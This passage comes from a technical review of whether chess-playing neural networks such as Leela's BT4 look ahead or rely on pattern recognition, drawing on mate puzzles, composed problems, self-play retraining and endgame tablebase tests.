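The same researchers found a similar pattern in Connect Four, where an exact solver can find the length of every forced win. In hard positions, their image model kept the win 81.5% of the time when it could win within three of its own moves, 84.9% when it needed four to seven, 79.5% when it needed eight to eleven, and 72.5% when it needed twelve or more. A model that chooses moves without search can therefore lose accuracy quite slowly as the required depth grows.

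### How a depth-limited engine fails

A fixed-depth search should fail abruptly on mates beyond its range. The University of Vermont's *The horizon problem* describes this kind of failure as unavoidable when a program can't search the whole game tree. The failure needn't be total, because a five-ply engine facing a mate in four has to rely on its evaluation only for the first move. If it chooses correctly, the remaining mate in three is within its range.

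How far a five-ply engine's score drops on longer mates depends on its evaluation. The mate, capture or check rule from *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* gives a rough guide to how a crude evaluation would do. The rule finds between 19% and 24% of the first moves on puzzles where Stockfish needs a depth of more than one. If it did equally well on mates, a five-ply engine that fell back on it would solve all the mates in three, about a fifth of the mates in four and perhaps one in twenty of the mates in five. BT4's scores drop much less, from 92.6% on mates in three to 77.2% on mates in four and 58.0% on mates in five.

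Measurements from a real engine support part of the prediction. In *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008) tested a research engine called Genesis on 434 mates in four, searched to eight plies, and 353 mates in five, searched to ten. Both depths are one ply more than the proof requires. They compared ways of skipping parts of the search tree. In null-move pruning, the engine lets one side pass its turn and searches the result to a reduced depth. If that side is still doing well enough, the engine abandons the branch, assuming that a real move would be at least as good as passing. A larger reduction saves more time but overlooks more threats. The "verified" version searches the branch a little further before abandoning it.

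| Pruning method | Mates in four solved (8 plies) | Mates in five solved (10 plies) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reduction of 1 ply | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| Standard, reduction of 2 plies | 88.7% | 82.7% |
| Standard, reduction of 3 plies | 87.3% | 81.0% |
| Verified, reduction of 3 plies | 99.3% | 96.3% |

With the mildest pruning, the engine finds nearly every mate within its range, and the extra two plies make little difference. A depth-limited search should produce this flat curve up to its limit, then a sudden drop. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu didn't test mates beyond the engine's range, so their results don't show the drop.

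With heavier pruning, the same engine misses 11% to 19% of mates within its nominal search depth, and it misses more of the longer ones. BT4's gradual decline is therefore evidence against a complete search to a fixed depth, but a selective search inside the network could produce the same kind of curve if it sometimes skipped an important line.

*Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela, using MCTS, examined 60 million positions without finding a forced mate. It missed the mate because it mostly searched the wrong first move, a capture that led to 92.5% of those positions. Leela searched that capture so heavily partly because the policy network favoured it. It found the mate only after the researchers supplied the first move.

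Stockfish's results on ordinary puzzles also form a smooth curve. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* reports the depths at which the engine first finds the recorded first move in 10,000 puzzles. Cumulatively, it has found 77.5% of these moves by depth 1, 89.9% by depth 3, 95.3% by depth 5 and 98.5% by depth 9. These totals slightly overestimate its score at each depth, because an engine can find the right move and then switch to another. The puzzles mix different kinds of tactics, so they allow only a loose comparison with BT4's results on mates. Length also can't fully explain BT4's curve, because composed mates show the opposite trend.

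### What self-play training changed

If the curve reflected a limit on how far BT4 can calculate, training that raised the scores for long mates might have extended that limit. Miłosz and colleagues ran a training experiment that helps examine this. They argue that BT4 learned to imitate a search, which isn't quite the same as learning to play well without one. So they had the network play against itself, choosing each move from a single pass, and adjusted it to favour moves that led to better positions. The training used 2,000 steps and about two million positions, little compared with the network's original training.

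The researchers tried several ways to stop the network from settling too early on a few moves. Their preferred method penalises the network for dropping moves that the original BT4 rated highly. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 81.4% on mates in four, and from 93.9% to 94.9% on a new set of 100,000 Lichess puzzles. The gains came mainly from longer mates, because mates in one and two had little room for improvement.

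To find where the gains came from, the researchers looked at individual decisions in the 100,000 puzzles. The original network chose the wrong move in 6,840 of 231,739 positions. The table shows how often the retrained network corrected these mistakes, grouped by the probability that the original network had assigned to the right move.

| Original probability of the right move | Mistakes | Corrected |
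|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | None |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | About 41% |

In 71% of the original mistakes, the right move was the network's second choice. Retraining corrected 29% of these, compared with 11% when the right move was third and about 5% when it was fourth or fifth. It corrected none of the 186 mistakes where the right move ranked sixth or lower. In the mistakes that retraining corrected, the original network had typically preferred its wrong move by only 6.5 percentage points.

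Self-play therefore seems to have tipped close decisions towards the right move, with little sign that it helped the network discover moves to which it had previously given a very low probability. The method makes this result likely, though, because the network learns only from moves it tries during self-play, and it rarely tries such moves. Much longer training might teach BT4 to find new kinds of moves. In this experiment, higher accuracy on long mates is weak evidence of deeper calculation.

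In some cases, another part of the original network favoured the correct move. One puzzle contains a queen sacrifice that forces mate in three moves. The policy ranked it third, but the value output gave White a 100% expected score after the sacrifice and at most 62% after the alternatives shown, so choosing by value would have selected the correct first move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* similarly reports that later layers can override a correct move. A failure on the mate suite therefore doesn't necessarily show that the network failed to recognise the mate.

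The experiment also shows that solution probability can be misleading when comparing networks with different training, because it depends on how concentrated a policy is as well as on how well it ranks the moves. One version was retrained with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. It solved 81.6% of the mates in four, more than the original network, but its solution probability on those puzzles was 0.037, compared with the original's 0.344. Even on mates in one, where its accuracy was 99.95%, its solution probability was only 0.399. The right move still ranked first, but the bonus had spread much of the remaining probability over poor moves.

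### Better at puzzles but worse at chess

Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version of BT4 on recorded Lichess puzzle solutions instead of self-play, starting from the same network and using the same number of training steps. They removed the test puzzles from its training data, then measured its accuracy on the 100,000-puzzle set, its accuracy on 20,000 puzzles rated at least 2400, and its playing strength without search.

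| Network | All puzzles | Puzzles rated 2400 or more | Elo compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BT4 | 93.9% | 60.0% | — |
| Self-play, preferred method | 94.9% | 62.7% | +12 |
| Trained on puzzles | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 |

Training on puzzles removed almost half of the original network's errors on the larger set, an improvement about three times as large as the best result from self-play. But the puzzle-trained network was far weaker in complete games, with 169 wins, 101 draws and 730 losses in 1,000 games against the original BT4.

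The researchers blame the mismatch between the training positions and those that arise in the network's own games. A plausible, more specific explanation is that the network learned to try tactics where they don't work. Every puzzle has a winning move, often a check or a sacrifice, so training only on puzzles doesn't teach a network when such moves fail. Most positions in a real game contain no winning tactic, so playing as if there were one could lose games. The published results don't establish whether this happened. The network might have become better at calculating tactics but worse at playing quiet positions, in which case its lower rating would conceal a real gain in lookahead.

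The result undermines the inference that a network with a higher puzzle score is better at looking ahead in general. A puzzle score measures success only in positions that have a solution, and training can raise it without improving ordinary play. The mate suite has the same limitation. Every position in it contains a forced mate, so it measures how often BT4 finds the mate but not how often BT4 would play a similar sacrifice where it doesn't lead to mate. The original network didn't learn from puzzles and plays strong complete games, so it is unlikely to sacrifice indiscriminately. But its accuracy on mates alone can't rule out subtler errors of this kind.

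Changing the positions slightly can provide the missing comparison. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* moved or removed one piece in each puzzle and used Stockfish to check whether the original solution was still best. The paper's image model kept its original move in 82.3% of positions where that move was still best, but in only 35.3% of those where another move had become clearly better. It found the new best move 39.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for copying the move from the most similar training position.

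In one puzzle, the model correctly sacrificed a rook to force mate in three. Adding a white bishop on c3 created a mate in one with the queen, and the model switched to it, so it wasn't reacting only to the general appearance of the position. But it played the old solution in more than a third of the positions where changing one piece had made another move clearly better.

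## Composed chess problems with a single winning move

Composed chess problems, unlike puzzles from real games, generally don't resemble the positions in a chess network's training data. A composer arranges the pieces so that one surprising move wins, often in a position that no sensible game would reach. Such positions should be harder for a network that relies on familiar patterns than for one that calculates.

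In September 2024, a critic used composed problems to challenge Jenner and colleagues' conclusion that Leela's network looks ahead. The critic thought the network might only have learned patterns that span several moves. For each problem, the critic recorded the network's preferred first move and its predicted chance that White would win. The critic reasoned that if the network had chosen the move because it had found the mate, it should also predict a win.

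### Choosing the problems

The problems came from the website of Schwalbe, the German society for chess composition.

| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Collected from the website | 193,704 |
| Ordinary rules, and Stockfish confirms the solution | 54,424 |
| Only one move wins | 1,895 |
| Of these, mates in fewer than ten moves | 1,274 |

The first filter removed "fairy" problems, which use invented pieces or rules that Leela never learned, and problems whose solutions Stockfish couldn't confirm. In all the remaining problems, White moves first and wins.

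The second cut removed far more, leaving about 3.5% of the validated problems. In a typical composed mate, White has an overwhelming advantage, and the difficulty lies in mating within the stated number of moves. Many other moves also win, but more slowly. Leela's training rewards winning, however long it takes, so a slower win isn't a mistake by that standard. Keeping only problems with a single winning move ensures that any wrong answer gives up the win.

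Selecting problems with a single winning move also affects the predicted winning chances. If every other move fails to win, White usually can't have a large, safe advantage, so a good static evaluation would rate many of these positions as balanced or bad for White. A network that hasn't found the winning move can therefore be expected to give low predictions, even if its general judgement is excellent.

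Compositions can also be extremely deep. Gijs van Breukelen composed Plaskett's Puzzle in 1970, but it is named after Jim Plaskett, an English grandmaster who showed it to players at a 1987 tournament in Brussels, where only Mikhail Tal solved it. A flaw in the original position lets Black escape mate, though White still wins. Moving one black knight fixes the flaw, and the forced mate then takes 29 plies. White gives up a knight, promotes a pawn to a queen, loses the queen almost immediately and eventually mates with a bishop.

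Leela failed to solve this puzzle in *Chess AI*, even after searching 60 million positions. The policy of the older Leela network in that study gave the right first move a probability of 7.4%, compared with 15.75% for a tempting capture. After the search, Leela still put White's winning chances after the right move at about 5%. Stockfish found the mate, but only at a nominal depth of about 40 plies, because it searches unpromising lines less deeply.

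### What the network found

Leela's network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. Since only one move wins, random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. The result is impressive for a network facing an unfamiliar kind of position, but it counts only first moves, so it doesn't show that the network could have finished the win.

The network solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. Human solvers and search programs tend to do the opposite, since a longer mate requires them to examine more positions.

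The network's predicted winning chances were low, averaging about 40% for mates where it chose the right move and about 30% for mates where it didn't, regardless of the length of the mate. The distributions for solved and unsolved problems looked broadly similar. When a person or a search program finds a forced mate, the estimated chance of winning rises sharply, but the network's predictions showed no such jump.

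A 40% chance of winning is far below the near-certainty that a forced mate should produce. It isn't a prediction of defeat, though, because the remaining 60% includes both draws and losses.

The critic also sorted the correctly solved problems by material. When White was far enough behind, the average predicted winning chance fell to nearly zero, even though the network had chosen the only winning move. Calculation is especially useful in such positions, since a player who sees a forced mate can ignore the missing pieces. The missing pieces apparently still lowered the network's value output, at least on average.

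The averages are consistent with the network having found the mate in a minority of the problems it solved. As an illustration, suppose it predicts a 100% chance of winning when it finds a mate and 30%, the average for unsolved mates, when it guesses. An average of 40% would then mean that it found the mate in about one in seven of the problems it solved. If finding a mate raised the prediction to only 70%, the proportion would be one in four. The proportion could also be zero because, as the critic pointed out, the solved problems might simply have looked better for White from the start.

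### Why longer compositions were easier

On ordinary Lichess mates, BT4's accuracy fell steadily with length. The opposite trend in compositions has several likely causes.

Some of the difference comes from scoring. Miłosz and colleagues scored whole lines, whereas the composed problems tested only the first move. But BT4's first-move accuracy also seems to fall as lines get longer, so scoring only the first move should reduce the decline but not reverse it.

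The critic argues that short compositions have more surprising first moves. The composer of a mate in two has little room for anything interesting after the first move, so most of the surprise has to come from that move. In a mate in eight, the first move can be a natural check and the clever idea can come later. A network that chooses natural-looking moves would then do better on the longer problem, even without calculating how the mate ends.

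The positions also come from a different source. A mate from a real game usually arises because one side already has a strong attack, and its first move is often a check or capture of a kind common in other games. Composers generally avoid such obvious first moves. The requirement for a single winning move may increase the difference. In a long mate where White would otherwise lose, White may have to give check after check to deny Black time, which makes the first move easier to guess. This last possibility is speculative, because the critic didn't report how often the solutions began with a check.

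If these explanations are right, accuracy rises with length mostly because the first moves of longer mates look more natural, so the rise isn't evidence that the network calculates long mates better than short ones. It also doesn't rule out some lookahead, since a large difference in how guessable the moves are could easily hide a small benefit from lookahead on short mates.

Overall accuracy was only slightly above half, and it was lower on shallow mates than on deeper ones, so Leela's network presumably missed many mates that a very modest search would find. BT4's 98.8% on ordinary mates in two is therefore poor evidence of a reliable three-ply search. The comparison isn't exact, because the critic probably used the older T82, the network in Jenner and colleagues' study. But the gap between 98.8% and roughly half is much larger than one would expect from the difference between the networks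 alone.

### Should a right move come with a winning evaluation?

The comparison of moves and evaluations grew out of a thought experiment that the critic proposed in an earlier discussion with Erik Jenner, the lead author of the lookahead study. In it, a network learns both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. Examples of one type of mating attack appear in the move-choice data but not in the mate-prediction data. The network would still learn to play the attack. It should also be able to predict the mate if it can follow its own predicted moves to the end and recognise the final position, but not if it relies on stored patterns, because it has never learned to connect this pattern with mate.

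Jenner expected the result to depend on how broad the missing type of attack was and how much computation the two predictions shared. If the type was narrow and the shared network large, Jenner thought the mate prediction would probably be right even without anything like a search. Jenner was much less sure about a broad type, such as all mates on the back rank. The experiment would require control over training, whereas the Schwalbe test could use a finished network.

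Using a finished network introduces a problem, because Leela's two outputs learn different things. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that nothing in AlphaZero's training requires them to agree. Apart from a term that keeps the network's parameters small, AlphaZero minimises

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

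where *z* is the result of the game, *v* is the predicted result, π(*a*) is the share of the search's visits that went to move *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the probability the policy gives that move. The first part trains the value output and the second trains the policy. The formula has no penalty for choosing a winning move while predicting a loss. The same is true of Leela's training.

The policy output compares the available moves with one another, while the value output estimates the result. If White is a rook down and every quiet move loses, a wild sacrifice may be the best practical chance even if it rarely works. A network could correctly rank the sacrifice first and also estimate that most positions of this kind are lost. If the sacrifice happens to force mate, the network has found the right move without proving that it works.

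Grupen and colleagues observed disagreements of this kind in small games with known solutions. They trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe until it played perfectly with search, then checked its value predictions in every legal position. Some were badly wrong, mostly in positions that training had rarely or never reached. In some of these positions, the policy chose a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. In Connect Four, they made the program play its lowest-rated moves to reach unusual positions. They found 52,768 endgame positions with large value errors.

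Composed problems are also unlike the positions reached in training, so Leela's value output may be unreliable on them for reasons unrelated to lookahead. But Grupen and colleagues' networks were tiny compared with Leela, so we can't infer from their results how often Leela's outputs disagree.

They also found substantial disagreement in a version trained from random starting positions, which had visited every tic-tac-toe position many times. This is weaker evidence than it seems because of how they measure disagreement. They convert the value *v* of each resulting position, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, into a move probability proportional to e^*v*. If one of seven moves wins and the other six lose, even perfect values give the winning move only about 55%, so a policy that correctly gives it 100% counts as disagreeing. The examples in which the policy picks a win and the value output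 predicts a loss don't have this problem.

Some evidence, however, suggests that Leela's value output can respond to particular winning lines. Its policy and value outputs share most of the network, and Jenner and colleagues report that their evidence of lookahead applies to both. In AXRP's *38.3* (2024), a podcast interview, Jenner also described an informal experiment on a few puzzles with two different first moves that led to mate. Disrupting the network's information about one of the moves left its evaluation high, but disrupting both made it fall sharply. In those puzzles, the value output seemed to depend on having at least one way to mate. Jenner's team never turned this into a systematic experiment, so it shows at most that the value output can respond in this way.

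In ordinary puzzles, a more favourable evaluation didn't mean that the policy was closer to finding the right move. Miłosz and colleagues looked at positions that BT4 got wrong but their retrained version got right. In the median case, BT4's predicted chance of winning exceeded its predicted chance of losing by only 0.02, which is an almost even evaluation. In positions that both versions got wrong, the median was higher, at 0.18.

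The same researchers examined six of the corrected positions in detail. In five, the original value output rated the position after the right move clearly higher than the one after the move BT4 had played. It could therefore detect the better continuation one ply later without taking it into account beforehand. The Schwalbe test would miss this because it used only the evaluation of the starting position. Evaluating the position after each legal move would give the network one ply of help, but it would distinguish problems where the winning move then stood out from those where it still did not.

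Given these results, a low evaluation is good evidence that the value output hadn't detected the mate, but weaker evidence that no part of the network had used a later move to choose the first one. A high evaluation wouldn't have proved calculation either, because a network can learn that a certain type of attack usually wins.

### Jenner's reply

Jenner interpreted the results differently. The problems might be so hard that Leela often couldn't work out, even roughly, why the winning move worked, and got the first move right partly by luck because it happened to look natural. Low winning chances would then show that Leela wasn't using lookahead on these particular problems. They wouldn't show that its moves and evaluations disagree when it does look ahead.

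Jenner and colleagues tried to avoid lucky guesses by discarding puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. If the weaker network gives the winning move less than 5% probability, the move probably isn't obvious, and a stronger network that chooses it is more likely to have detected the tactic behind it.

Jenner made several predictions that would help to check this interpretation:

- The interventions that had revealed lookahead in the filtered puzzles would have smaller effects on the Schwalbe problems.
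- The weaker network would give a non-trivial probability to many of the winning first moves.
- Leela would be much less confident in its moves than on the filtered puzzles, though Jenner called this an easy prediction because the filter required a probability above 50%.
- Leela would often go wrong later in the solution after choosing the right first move.

The second and fourth predictions would be especially useful to test. If the weak network also rated the same first moves highly, and the strong one then failed to find the follow-up moves, the score of just over 50% would be weak evidence of calculation.

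The critic had considered filtering the problems with a weaker network but expected the objection that the test had deliberately selected problems transformers are bad at, then shown that a larger transformer is bad at them too. This is a fair concern about overall accuracy, because such a filter would lower the score by design. It matters less for comparing Leela's moves with its evaluations. An experimenter could take only the problems that the weaker network misses and Leela solves, then check whether Leela's predicted winning chance is high. This sample would be too selective to measure Leela's general ability, but it would test the evaluations where a right move is least likely to be a lucky guess.

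The critic and Jenner partly agreed. The critic accepted that the results were compatible with Leela relying mostly on pattern recognition, with occasional help from lookahead. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from lookahead, and that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns. But the critic also concluded that one could rule out deliberate calculation as a substantial source of Leela's success in puzzles and in predicting results. Jenner thought this went too far, because the test used a narrow set of problems that might be too hard to represent Leela's strength.

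Jenner's objection seems right about the scope of the conclusion. The results make it unlikely that Leela regularly calculates these compositions to mate, but they don't measure what it does in the easier tactical positions that occur in games. In the AXRP interview three months later, Jenner guessed that some lookahead always happens, but that simpler heuristics often determine the move without it. The Schwalbe results don't contradict this, since Leela could look ahead without reaching the mate.

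The critic also proposed fine-tuning Leela on helpmates, in which Black cooperates with White to get checkmated. A general procedure for looking ahead would still be useful, because the pieces move as before and only the goal has changed. Many patterns learned from competitive games would be useless or misleading, because Black is now trying to get mated. If Leela learned helpmates much faster than its stored patterns could explain, that would suggest it had a general look-ahead procedure.

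Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly through something closer to pattern recognition than search. Leela already has information about how pieces move and which squares they attack, which would help with any kind of chess problem. Fast learning would therefore be ambiguous evidence about search, and so would slow learning, because any search inside Leela is probably specific to competitive chess. In Jenner and colleagues' original announcement, Jenner considered it quite unlikely that Leela contains a general search that one could redirect to a new goal. A network could look ahead well when both sides play to win and still have to relearn almost everything for helpmates, where one side helps the other.

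## Endgames whose exact depth is known

Chess endgames with only a few pieces can be used as tests in which both the right move and its depth are certain. Programs have solved every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and stored the results in databases called endgame tablebases. A tablebase gives the result of each position with best play, and usually the distance to checkmate or another milestone. It includes positions where a tempting move fails, so a network can't raise its score by attacking indiscriminately, as it might on puzzles.

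### How a tablebase measures depth

Lichess' *Op1*, which introduces a partial tablebase for eight pieces, explains that a program builds a tablebase by working backwards from checkmate. The program first marks every position that is already mate. If a player can move to one of these, they win in one ply. If all of a player's moves lead to positions the opponent wins, they lose. The program repeats these steps until it can't mark any more positions, and the rest are draws. Captures lead to endgames with fewer pieces, so the program has to solve those first.

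In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller used tablebases to test Leela with and without search. They sorted positions by *decision depth*, which has a different definition for wins and draws:

- In a won position, decision depth is the number of plies to mate if the winner plays the fastest win and the loser holds out as long as possible.
- In a drawn position where some moves lose, it is the longest distance to mate after any of the losing moves. Haque's thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, gives an example in which Black has two drawing moves and three that lose, with mate 15, 15 and 17 plies away. The decision depth is 17.

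A program would need to see roughly this far to prove its choice all the way to mate, but a much shallower calculation is often enough. In queen against rook, a player who wins the rook for nothing can stop calculating, because queen against lone king is a known win. Luck also matters more when several moves win. The longest win with king, queen and rook against king and queen takes 131 plies, but White starts in check and has only four king moves, two of which win. Leela's policy ranks one of the winning moves first without any search. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, therefore call decision depth a rough measure of difficulty.

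### The same network with and without search

Haque, Wei and Müller tested three endgames with three pieces and six with four. They left out endgames that offer few chances to go wrong, such as bishop against lone king, which is always a draw. They kept only positions in which the legal moves lead to at least two different results. A mistake is a move that changes the result, so a move that only delays a win doesn't count.

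The stronger of the two networks was a convolutional network from 2021 with a self-play rating of 3062. The table shows its mistakes in the four-piece endgames, first when it played its most probable move and then when it used 400 MCTS simulations per move. Each side has a king in addition to the pieces listed.

| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes without search | Per million | Mistakes with search | Per million |
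|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 1,496 | 36 | 18 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 2,539 | 46 | 29 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 104 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 4,412 | 423 | 89 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 1,419 | 13 | 3 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 2,398 | 196 | 36 |

In queen against rook, the network alone makes a mistake in about one position in 394, compared with one in 34,000 with search. In pawn against pawn, the figures are one in 227 and one in 11,200. Over all six endgames, a search of 400 simulations reduces the total from 47,581 mistakes to 714. With 800 simulations the total falls to 249, and with 1,600 it falls to 89. In the three-piece endgames, the network alone makes only five mistakes, all with king and pawn against king, and it makes none with search.

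The researchers also tested an early version of the network, after only 60 training updates. In queen against rook, this early network made 141,104 mistakes without search and 3,750 with a search of 400 simulations, slightly fewer than the strong network made without search. In the other four-piece endgames, the strong network without search made fewer mistakes than the early network with search.

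### Mistakes at shallow and deep positions

A chart in Haque and colleagues' talk shows that, in queen against rook, the strong network with search made mistakes only at decision depths of 35 or more. Haque's thesis reports that a few shallow errors remained with search in queen against queen and pawn against queen, so this cutoff doesn't apply to every endgame.

The search can't have examined every line to a depth of 35 plies. If each side had about 15 legal moves, there would be 225 sequences of two plies and 3,375 of three, so 400 simulations could cover every line for only two plies. The search relied on value estimates along a few lines. Therefore, even for a program known to search, the depth at which mistakes begin isn't the number of plies it looks ahead.

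The network alone, by contrast, made mistakes even at very low decision depths, and its error rate was highest at depths with few positions in the tablebase. Haque concludes that the policy's accuracy follows the number of positions at each depth more closely than the depth itself. The pattern also appeared in a 1% sample of positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen, where the network made mistakes in 1.86% of positions without search and 0.09% with 400 simulations.

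Rarity may help distinguish calculation from learned coverage, because rarity alone should make a position harder for a network that relies on familiarity, but not for one that calculates. Even shallow positions can be rare. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) counts 175,168 positions with king and rook to move against a lone king, of which only 1,512 (0.9%) are mates in one.

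A network that stored the right move for every position in an endgame would make no mistakes at any depth, without calculating. Garrido Merchán had language models write the weights of game-playing networks directly, with no training. In one pair of networks, the weights contain the distance to mate for every position with rook or queen against lone king. These networks force mate from every position using a single pass per move and no search, in at most 16 moves with the rook and 10 with the queen. Networks that the same language model wrote using general rules instead of stored distances could force mate against every defence from only 8.66% of the rook positions and 29.16% of the queen positions. Perfect accuracy in a small endgame therefore doesn't prove that a network calculates, although nobody has shown that Leela's trained networks store endgames in this way.

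### Rarity, depth and training data

The longest wins in an endgame tend to be rare, so a high error rate on them could be due to either their depth or their rarity. Shallow but rare positions are more informative, but there is the least data on them. At a depth with only 50 positions, one mistake changes the error rate by two percentage points.

More seriously, the researchers counted positions in the tablebases, not in the network's training games, and the two counts could be very different. Every game that continues to checkmate passes through a mate in one, however small a share of the tablebase such positions make up. But many games with queen against rook reach mate only after the rook has been captured, so they contain no mates with the rook still on the board. Haque lists counting the training positions at each depth as future work. Without those counts, the study supports the coverage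 explanation but doesn't test it directly.

Leela's training may also have favoured search in this comparison. *TB Rescoring* (killrducky, 2018) describes a trial in which the Leela project replaced self-play results with tablebase results once few enough pieces remained. *Joking FTW, Seriously* (Leela Chess Zero, 2021) describes a tool the project used to correct results in its training data and pass the corrections back to earlier positions. The project had run a version of this tool on data from T60, the training run that produced both tested networks.

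If the T60 networks were trained on corrected results, their value output was trained with exact information about these endgames. The correction described in 2018 changed the game results but not the move probabilities that the policy was trained to match. Since MCTS depends heavily on the value output, some of its advantage over the policy could come from better training of that output. Haque, Wei and Müller don't discuss this possibility. The tablebase positions also lacked the preceding moves that Leela's network normally receives, which may have made the policy less accurate than it would be in a game.

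### When policy and search disagree

Correcting the policy can take very little search, as in one queen-against-queen position. White has a king on a7 and a queen on d3, Black has a king on c6 and a queen on h1, and it is Black's move. Haque gives the position's decision depth as 5.

Black wins by moving the queen to g1 with check. Moving it to a1 is also check, but White can block by moving the queen to a6, which checks Black. Black's best reply is to exchange queens, which leaves only the two kings and a draw. This drawing line takes four plies.

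The policy gives the drawing check a slightly higher probability (10.65%) than the winning one (9.74%). But the value output, which ranges from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, is 0.0067 after the drawing check and 0.3477 after the winning one. The search switches to the winning move after a few simulations because the difference in value outweighs the difference in policy probability.

The policy's choice suggests that it doesn't reliably calculate even four plies ahead. The search didn't need to reach mate to correct the mistake, because comparing the value outputs for the positions one ply later is enough, even though the value output is well short of a certain win. A player using the state-value rule would therefore have found the move. Haque, Wei and Müller didn't test that rule, so we can't tell how many of the corrected mistakes required more than one ply of lookahead.

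In 19 of the four-piece positions, the policy was right while searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations were all wrong. In one of them, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by advancing the pawn two squares, while moving the king to b3 only draws. After the pawn move, both sides promote to a queen. White then drives Black's king from b1 to d1 with queen checks and checks it again from a1. When the king leaves the first rank, White takes the black queen behind it.

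That final check comes on the 15th ply. The search only starts to find the win at about 2,200 simulations, and it plays the pawn move from 2,700 onwards. The policy picks the pawn move immediately, but gives it 35.6% against 34.8% for the king move, and the value output slightly favours the king move. The decision depth is 33, but such a narrow preference is almost no evidence that the network found the winning line.

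### Tests of later networks

The 2021 error counts describe one network and may not hold for others. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, ran a similar test on Stockfish and another Leela network, which also seems to have been convolutional. Without search, this Leela network gave up the win in 173 of 18,081 winning positions (0.96%) with queen against lone king. The strong 2021 network made no mistakes in that endgame. The researchers matched the two programs at a rating of 2850, so they may not have used the best Leela network available.

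The side with the queen can spoil the win only by stalemating the lone king or letting it capture the queen. Either happens by the opponent's next turn, so a two-ply search would have avoided all 173 mistakes, whatever the decision depth. The mistakes are few, but they show that this network didn't reliably check even the immediate consequences of its moves.

The network did much better when it could attack something. In rook against pawn, the published figures imply that it failed to keep about 0.14% of wins when the pawn was under attack and 1.6% when the pawn was safe. Captures are both easy to calculate and very common in training, so the difference could reflect either calculation or familiarity. Sadmine and colleagues didn't sort their results by depth.

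No published test appears to sort the mistakes of a transformer from 2025 or 2026 by exact tablebase depth. Leela Chess Zero reports that BT4's policy is 270 Elo stronger than that of the project's best convolutional network, so BT4 would probably make fewer mistakes than the 2021 network. But a higher rating doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes would depend on depth or on rarity.

Larger tablebases would make such a test more informative. Seven-piece tablebases cover about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions, according to Lichess, or more than two million for each of BT4's 191 million parameters. BT4 couldn't store each position separately, but it could have learned general patterns that cover many of them.

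## Indecision in won positions and draws by repetition

Searchless models sometimes fail to win from winning positions. Ruoss and colleagues report two such errors in DeepMind's transformers. In an overwhelmingly won position, the model may switch between winning plans without completing any of them. It may also let the same position occur three times, which allows the opponent to claim a draw. Each error has a possible cause that is simpler than a failure to plan ahead. The model may switch plans because the values it learned to predict don't distinguish a quick win from a slow one, and it may repeat positions because its input leaves out earlier ones.

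### A mate in five instead of a mate in three

In one game, the transformer with 9 million parameters played White against a human with a Lichess blitz rating of 2145. White could force mate in three by moving a knight to h6 with check. The model gave check with a knight on d6 instead, which forces mate in five.

This move keeps the win, but later moves may lose it, because the model evaluates each position afresh and carries no plan from one move to the next. It may continue the mate in five or play the first move of a different mate. Ruoss and colleagues warn that small chances of a mistake add up over a longer game. For example, if the model had a 0.5% chance of spoiling a win on each move, its chance of spoiling it at some point would be about 2.5% over five moves and 22% over 50.

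This play is arbitrary in the sense that the move with the highest value in one position may not fit the same plan as the move with the highest value in the next. The researchers describe it as somewhat random, but on Lichess the model adds a little randomness only in the first five moves of a game. After that it always plays the move with the highest value, so the same position always gets the same move.

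### Where the values stop rising

The training labels gave every forced mate a winning chance of 100%. A mate in three therefore had the same label as a mate in five, and nothing in the labels showed the model that the shorter mate was better.

Dividing the values into bins creates more ties. With 128 bins, each covers about 0.78 percentage points, and the top one starts at 127/128, or 99.22%. The conversion formula gives the advantage at which a position enters the top bin:

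100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208·*c*)) = 100 × 127/128

e^(0.00368208·*c*) = 127

*c* = ln 127 / 0.00368208 ≈ 1,316.

Any advantage above about 13 pawns therefore goes into the same top bin as a forced mate. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine pawns and a rook five, so a player ahead by both is already in that bin. A player 20 pawns ahead could give away a rook and stay in it.

The formula also compresses differences long before that point. A bin covers about 8 centipawns close to equality, but the second-highest bin covers about 190, from 1,125 to 1,316, and the highest has no upper limit.

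Adding bins raises the ceiling only slowly. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks with different numbers of bins and tested them on 1,000 puzzles. The table adds the advantage at which each network's top bin begins, calculated from the same formula.

| Bins | Top bin starts at | Advantage in centipawns | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.75% | 735 | 83.0% |
| 32 | 96.88% | 933 | 83.0% |
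| 64 | 98.44% | 1,125 | 84.4% |
| 128 | 99.22% | 1,316 | 83.8% |
| 256 | 99.61% | 1,505 | 83.7% |

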